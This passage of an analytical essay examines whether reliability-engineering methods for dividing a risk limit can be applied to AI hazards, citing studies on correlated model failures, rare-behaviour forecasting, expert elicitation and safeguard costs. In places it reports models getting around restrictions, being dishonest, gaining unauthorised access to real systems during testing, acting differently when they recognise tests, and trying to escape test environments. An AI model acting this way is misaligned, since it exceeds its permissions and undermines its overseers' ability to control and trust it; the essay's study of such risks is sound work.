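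Similar decisions can also occur without a shared fault. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to select a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had chosen independently at random. But all the firms were filling the same kind of job, and good human recruiters would also have agreed about some of the unsuitable applicants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes some people more likely to be shut out entirely. They also warn against a quick analogy with farming, where planting a single crop raises the risk of losing the whole harvest. But their argument is about fair decisions and doesn't remove the problem in the ten-model example, where the shared event is a failure by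 definition.

Where dependence remains, analysts can try to model it. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a formula in which each model j has a hidden score on each question:

Z_j = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · ξ_j

The model answers wrongly if its score falls below a threshold. U is a random number shared by all the models and can be read as how easy the question is. ξ_j is a separate random number for each model. The models fail independently if ρ is 0, and they always fail together if ρ is 1 and they all have the same threshold. Analysts can estimate ρ from how often pairs of models fail on the same question.

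In Chen's results, the formula underestimated how often all the models fail together. The 67 models had an average ρ of 0.78, from which the formula predicts that all of them will be wrong on 2.1 percent of the mathematics problems, but they were all wrong on 5.2 percent. Giving each pair of models its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3 percent, and a different formula, which allows for more joint failures, raised it to 2.6 percent.

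The fitted models underestimated the risk, and the gap widened as Chen added more models. They are still much better than assuming independence, and an error of this size is tolerable in many engineering estimates. Chen attributes the gap to something that affects every model at once and that comparing pairs cannot detect. An analyst could add a separate term for it, as the beta-factor model does, but would have to estimate its size from observed joint failures, of which Chen had 17. If the ten models in the earlier example shared a tenth of their failures, a regulator would wait a million years on average to see the first joint failure.

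## Whether failure rates and improvement costs are known for AI hazard sources

Even with a list of hazard sources and a separate entry for their shared causes of failure, a regulator needs each source's failure rate to divide a risk limit by the ARINC method. To divide it at the lowest cost, the regulator needs to know how much it costs to make each source safer. Researchers have begun to measure both, but mostly for misbehaviour by models, which is several steps away from the harm the limit covers.

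### Counting misbehaviour

Developers can count common misbehaviour by running automated monitors over their models' output. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that Anthropic's monitors found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 2 in a million. These figures are upper limits on what the monitors recognised. A true rate of 1 in 10 million would also be below 1 in 10,000, so an upper limit is little help in deciding a source's share of the reliability goal.

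Incidents are harder to turn into rates. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Three incidents in that many runs, for example, would give a rate of about 1 in 47,000. But Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the rate would depend mainly on how often people misconfigure a test. It might be much higher than 1 in 47,000 among runs with an open connection, and it should be close to zero among the rest.

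Conditions also change after an incident. Anthropic's October 2026 report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described unintended actions its models had taken on real websites, and the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension was sensible, but it means the earlier record no longer describes how the company runs its tests.

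Public records of AI-assisted attacks are even sparser. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a summary of a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities don't record whether an attacker used AI. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so failure rates measured in testing may not hold in use.

### Forecasting rare answers from a small sample

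A test with 1,000 queries will probably miss a dangerous answer that occurs once in a million, but a model that handles billions of queries will give that answer many times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, presents a way to forecast such answers before any appear.

They start by estimating, for each test query, the probability p that the model would give the dangerous answer if someone asked repeatedly. A query that gets a refusal every time in a short test may still have a small p. They then look at the riskiest queries in the sample and work out how the largest p grows as the number of queries, n, increases. It approximately follows

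−ln(largest p) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest test queries.

In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a p of 10^−6, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of 10^−4.8, or 1 in 63,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a fifth. The formula predicts that it will shrink by another fifth with every further tenfold increase in queries, to 10^−3.84 (1 in 6,900) for 10,000 queries and 10^−3.07 (about 1 in 1,200) for 100,000.

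The probability of at least one dangerous answer among n queries is then

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2) … (1 − pn)

which is the series formula with queries in place of subsystems.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than checking every answer that might help. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes tested, their forecasts for the riskiest query were too low 34 percent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to the scores, were too low 72 percent of the time.

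This is probably the best evidence that anyone can estimate rare failure rates for AI models, but two limits matter for allocation. The researchers assumed that people would send the same kinds of queries after release as in the test, whereas attackers adapt. The forecast also covers only dangerous answers, which cause harm only if somebody acts on them successfully.

Later work on finding rare behaviours has made uneven progress. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour, using simple stand-ins such as profanity or a sudden change of language. None of the earlier training methods beat the plain baseline of sampling until genuine examples turn up and then training the model on them. This baseline is likely to need the most sampling for the rarest behaviours, which a regulator would most want to study.

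### Asking experts about the remaining steps

Researchers have mostly asked experts to estimate how much actual harm a model's abilities would lead to. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) chose one step of one scenario, in which criminals break into a large company and try to create and install malware. They told the experts that the criminals would succeed 25 percent of the time without AI. They then showed the experts hacking exercises of increasing difficulty from a test called Cybench. For each exercise, they asked how likely the criminals would be to succeed if it were the hardest one their AI model could solve.

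The experts' answers implied a success rate of 30 to 35 percent with the models of early 2025, and 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. Seven experts completed the study, but the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question. The other five worked in two groups that disagreed. For the second-hardest exercise, the three experts in one group gave final estimates of 55 to 60 percent, and the two in the other group both gave 33 percent.

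More testing of the models would not have settled this disagreement. The first group thought the harder exercises resembled real malware development, while the second thought real attacks were messier, so a model's skill at isolated puzzles would help only a little. The scenario has six components, including the number of attackers and the damage per attack. If the groups had differed by the same factor on each component, always in the same direction, their estimates of total harm would have differed about thirtyfold.

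Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one kind, a ransomware attack on a smaller company. Each expert had to supply 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, so the researchers also used a language model to simulate experts for all nine kinds of attack. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70 percent. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The researchers advised against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

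These estimates can also go wrong in how they combine the steps. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. With ten inputs, 45 pairs might be related, and nobody has the data to estimate 45 correlations.

Another option is to use broad bands of likelihood instead of precise figures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) borrows from the nuclear industry's method of tracing how an initial fault could lead to an accident. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), assessors using this approach place each scenario in a band based on the probabilities that the capability exists, that someone misuses it and that the misuse causes harm. This is a more honest way to express what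 they know, but the bands are too wide for setting shares. If two sources are in the same band and it spans a factor of ten, the right share for either one could be anywhere from 9 to 91 percent of their combined budget.

Some sources don't even have a band. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the expected yearly harm from each route as

number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

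They filled in the formula for cyberattacks with their own assumptions, starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a figure. A regulator can't use ARINC to divide a limit between the two routes with a rough number for only one of them.

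Estimates for AI as a whole don't help either, because they are far apart and aren't broken down by model or by route to harm. Lawfare cites a 2023 survey in which the median expert put the probability of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 5 percent, while the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts it above 50 percent.

### Rates that change within months

ARINC assumes that each failure rate stays constant. For AI, both the models and the number of people using them are changing quickly.

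METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that it completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In November 2026, it reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, a tenfold increase in a year. A longer time horizon means a model fails less often at ordinary work. It doesn't measure how often the model causes harm, but a model that can complete longer tasks can also complete longer harmful ones.

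Cybersecurity tests show that this can happen abruptly. Anterola and colleagues collected results from a simulated company network in which a full attack takes 32 steps.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
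| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

A failure rate based on the February results would have been out of date by April. The April results are also imprecise. Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 3 to 56 percent, and an earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview recorded only three successes, compared with six in April. The models also did better when the testers let them generate more text, so the rate depends partly on how much an attacker is willing to spend.

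If a source's failure rate doubled every 3.6 months, the source would cause 3.9 times as many failures over the year as its January rate implied. Shares under ARINC would still be right if every source's rate rose by the same factor, because they depend only on the ratios between rates. But if two sources started the year with equal rates and only one doubled at that pace, each would get half the budget in January, and the faster-growing one would get 91 percent by December.

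Growth in use also raises the yearly failure rate, which quadruples if both the number of uses and the chance of harm per use double. A regulator could reallocate every few months, but would need new evidence each time. By the 3/λ rule, showing that a model fails in fewer than 1 in a million uses takes about three million uses without a failure. Developers of popular models could collect those in a day if they could recognise every failure, but there is no comparable way to gather evidence on yearly rates of serious harm before the model is obsolete.

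### What the uncertainty does to ARINC

Suppose a regulator knows only that each of two sources has a yearly failure probability somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If the first is at the bottom of the range and the second at the top, ARINC gives the first

0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1 percent

of the budget. If they are the other way round, it gets 99 percent.

Large errors are plausible, even though the extremes are unlikely. If the two rates are unrelated and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range on a logarithmic scale, there is a 27 percent chance that the first source should get less than a tenth of the budget or more than nine-tenths. Since the regulator has the same information about both sources, the only defensible choice is to give each half. ARINC then produces the same result as equal apportionment but takes much more work.

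The best forecasting method can be wrong by nearly as much. Two sources with the same true rate would get shares of 1 and 99 percent if one forecast were ten times too low and the other ten times too high.

### The price of a safeguard

Published figures do show what developers give up to add some safeguards, though in several different units. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from a model's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent. Part of what Moonshot gave up was hacking ability, some of which defenders would have found useful.

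How much safer the model became depends on how many times an attack needs it to succeed. If the test score is the chance of success, the risk from an attack that needs one success fell by about a tenth, from 90.5 to 81 percent. For an attack that needs ten successes in a row, the chance of completing it fell from 37 percent (0.905^10) to 12 percent (0.81^10).

Safety classifiers, separate models that block dangerous questions and answers, use extra computing power and cause some needless refusals. In automated tests that Anthropic published in 2025, its Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get around a model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 percent. They increased computing use by 23.7 percent and led the model to refuse an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests.

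Cost-weighted allocation needs a cost curve, but this result covers only one improvement from one starting point. Both of the simple cost curves used earlier can fit it, but they give different costs for the next improvement. If every halving of the success rate adds the same computing cost, getting from 4.4 to 2.2 percent would add 5.5 percentage points to that cost. If cost is inversely proportional to the success rate, it would add 25. The curve also changes over time. In early 2026, Anthropic described newer classifiers that needed about a fortieth of the computing power of a baseline version.

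Even a complete curve of this kind would relate cost to blocked attempts, not to harm prevented. Anterola and colleagues calculated how far a developer would have to reduce dangerous access to a Mythos-level model to keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year. Under their central assumptions, dangerous access would have to fall to about 1.5 percent of what it would be if the model were open to the public. They stress that nobody has shown that any existing combination of customer checks and monitoring achieves this reduction. If auditors measured the reduction at several levels of spending, the results would be much closer to the curve designers need.

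### One safeguard, several sources

Cost-weighted allocation also assumes that each source has its own cost curve, but a single AI safeguard often covers several sources. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors models during testing and blocks any that try to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. A similar system could protect against both misuse by customers and unintended actions by the model itself.

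Suppose a shared monitor costs $10 million and halves the risk from both cyberattacks and biological weapons, while a filter for either one costs $6 million and halves only that risk. Two teams with separate goals, one for each risk, would each buy a filter because it costs less than the monitor. Together they would spend $12 million, which is $2 million more than the monitor would cost for the same reduction in both risks.

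A regulator could avoid this problem by allocating money among safeguards instead of allocating risk among sources. It would list the available safeguards, estimate how much each reduces the risk from every source, and look for the cheapest combination that keeps the total risk within the limit. That choice would determine each source's share of the risk. This is a sound way to handle shared costs, but it requires even more estimates of the kind that are missing.

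### The five methods applied to AI

A regulator needs a number to divide before using any of the methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the UK's nuclear limits as an example, under which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI has no equivalent limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of the developers it reviewed expressed the risk they would tolerate as a probability multiplied by a severity. xAI came closest for misuse, but it specified only the severity, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible".

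Many developers prefer to estimate marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains that absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. Marginal risks are easier to judge, but adding them up doesn't give the total risk. If ten equally dangerous models are available, each developer can say that its own model adds almost nothing, because an attacker could use any of the other nine. The ten marginal risks then add up to very little, even if the models together create a large risk.

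With a total in hand, the regulator would find these inputs for each method:

| Method | What exists | What someone could estimate | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal apportionment | Lists of models and developers | Which entries are of similar size | An agreed way of counting |
| AGREE | Developers' counts of users and queries | How the danger differs between kinds of use | The chance that a model's failure leads to serious harm |
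| ARINC | Rates of common misbehaviour | Rates of rare dangerous answers | Rates of serious harm |
| Feasibility of objectives | Experts willing to give ratings | Ratings for each source | Evidence that the ratings match actual risk |
| Cost-weighted | Prices of a few safeguards | Prices of stronger versions | The harm that each safeguard prevents |

AGREE is useful here because a module could be one query, or one task that an AI agent carries out. If two developers handle nine billion and one billion queries a year, AGREE would give them 90 and 10 percent of the budget, so every query would have the same permitted failure probability. Developers already have these counts, and they would not get a larger share of the budget by splitting one product into two.

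Queries are less alike than vacuum tubes were, yet a request for a recipe and an instruction to an agent with access to a bank's systems would each count as one module. A developer could also get a larger allowance by attracting more harmless traffic. As total use grew, the limit for every query would have to become stricter to keep total risk the same. The aviation limit instead stays fixed and lets total risk grow with the number of flights.

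The importance factor would be the probability that a failure, such as a dangerous answer, leads to the harm that the goal is meant to limit. It would be low for a weak model, whose bad advice might be useless, and higher for a capable one. The expert studies estimate parts of it, but only for a few kinds of cyberattack. Halving the importance factor doubles the number of failures permitted, so if it is known only to lie between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the highest possible number is 100 times the lowest.

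Experts can always supply the ratings that the feasibility method needs. One objection is that these ratings only rank things. Another is that the method gives the newest technology the largest share of the budget. If two models had the same ratings except for state of the art, where an established model scored 2 and a new one scored 10, the new model would get 83 percent of the budget.

This can be reasonable in a spacecraft, since the mission can't fly without a guidance system. The public doesn't need a particular new model in the same way, and a developer that can't make it safe enough can delay it. Novelty also makes an estimate less certain, which is a reason for more caution. The best counterargument is that a developer may be unable to show that a model without a track record meets a strict goal, so the goal would in effect ban the model. One compromise would be to give a new model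 a small allowance for limited release, hold the rest in reserve, and increase the allowance as evidence accumulates.

### Proposals to divide an AI risk limit

A few researchers have proposed dividing a limit anyway. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes a developer's risk tolerance as a budget that the developer can "spend" on different capabilities. For example, a company that wanted to improve its model's coding ability might give a larger share to the risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Experts would guide the division, considering the benefits of each capability and the company's strategy.

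This resembles cost-weighted allocation, since a benefit the company gives up is a cost of being stricter. But the company would receive much of the benefit while other people bore most of the risk, so it would have a reason to favour its most profitable capabilities. Under the framework, regulators should ideally set the total through a democratic process. That would limit the overall harm, but the company could still decide who is exposed to it.

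Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide risk by component instead:

total risk ≈ risk from data + risk from hardware + risk from models

Their system would monitor an AI product's behaviour, infer which component caused any unexpected event, and keep updating the three estimates, which is an advantage when rates change within months. They say that the sum doesn't assume the components are independent, and that behaviour alone may not reveal which component is responsible. For instance, a flaw in the data reaches users only through a model trained on it. The shares therefore depend partly on a convention for assigning blame, and a team that agreed on the facts could still dispute its share.

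*Quantified Risk Budgeting*, an online proposal, draws on practice in nuclear power, aviation, finance and medicine. It describes verification as the weakest part of AI safety because tests of AI systems lack the track record of industrial safety audits. It also cites the safety factors of 100 to 1,000 that pharmacologists use when they are unsure of a safe dose. Such a margin could compensate for uncertain failure rates, but a source allowed 1 failure in 100,000 years would then need an estimated rate of at most 1 in 10 million years.

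Sceptics think such numbers mislead. At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, participants doubted that the available data justified more detailed models, and the summary warns of "a false sense of accuracy". There are no past AI catastrophes to check a risk model against. Any list of scenarios is also incomplete, so the total may be only a lower bound, whereas showing that a limit has been met requires an upper bound.

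Those who favour rough numbers reply that regulators and developers have to make decisions anyway, and that disagreements are easier to see in numbers than in vague words. Murray, Barrett and colleagues give the example of a prediction that AI will increase damage tenfold, which is clearly wrong if the damage stays the same, whereas a prediction of a "significant" increase is hard to refute. Jackson and colleagues add that two models may give different estimates of the total harm but still show that the same safeguard would help most.

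That last point is a good argument for using rough numbers to choose safeguards, but allocation is more demanding because it requires the ratio between sources. Once a regulator has turned that ratio into a permitted share, a developer may treat the share as an entitlement. Whether the numbers are good enough depends on how far apart the sources' failure probabilities are. Suppose one source has a yearly failure probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and another between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a million. Each is uncertain by a factor of 100, as in the earlier example, but the second can't warrant more than 1 percent of the budget. Rough estimates could justify concentrating on the first source, though they couldn't settle a dispute between two developers whose ranges overlap.
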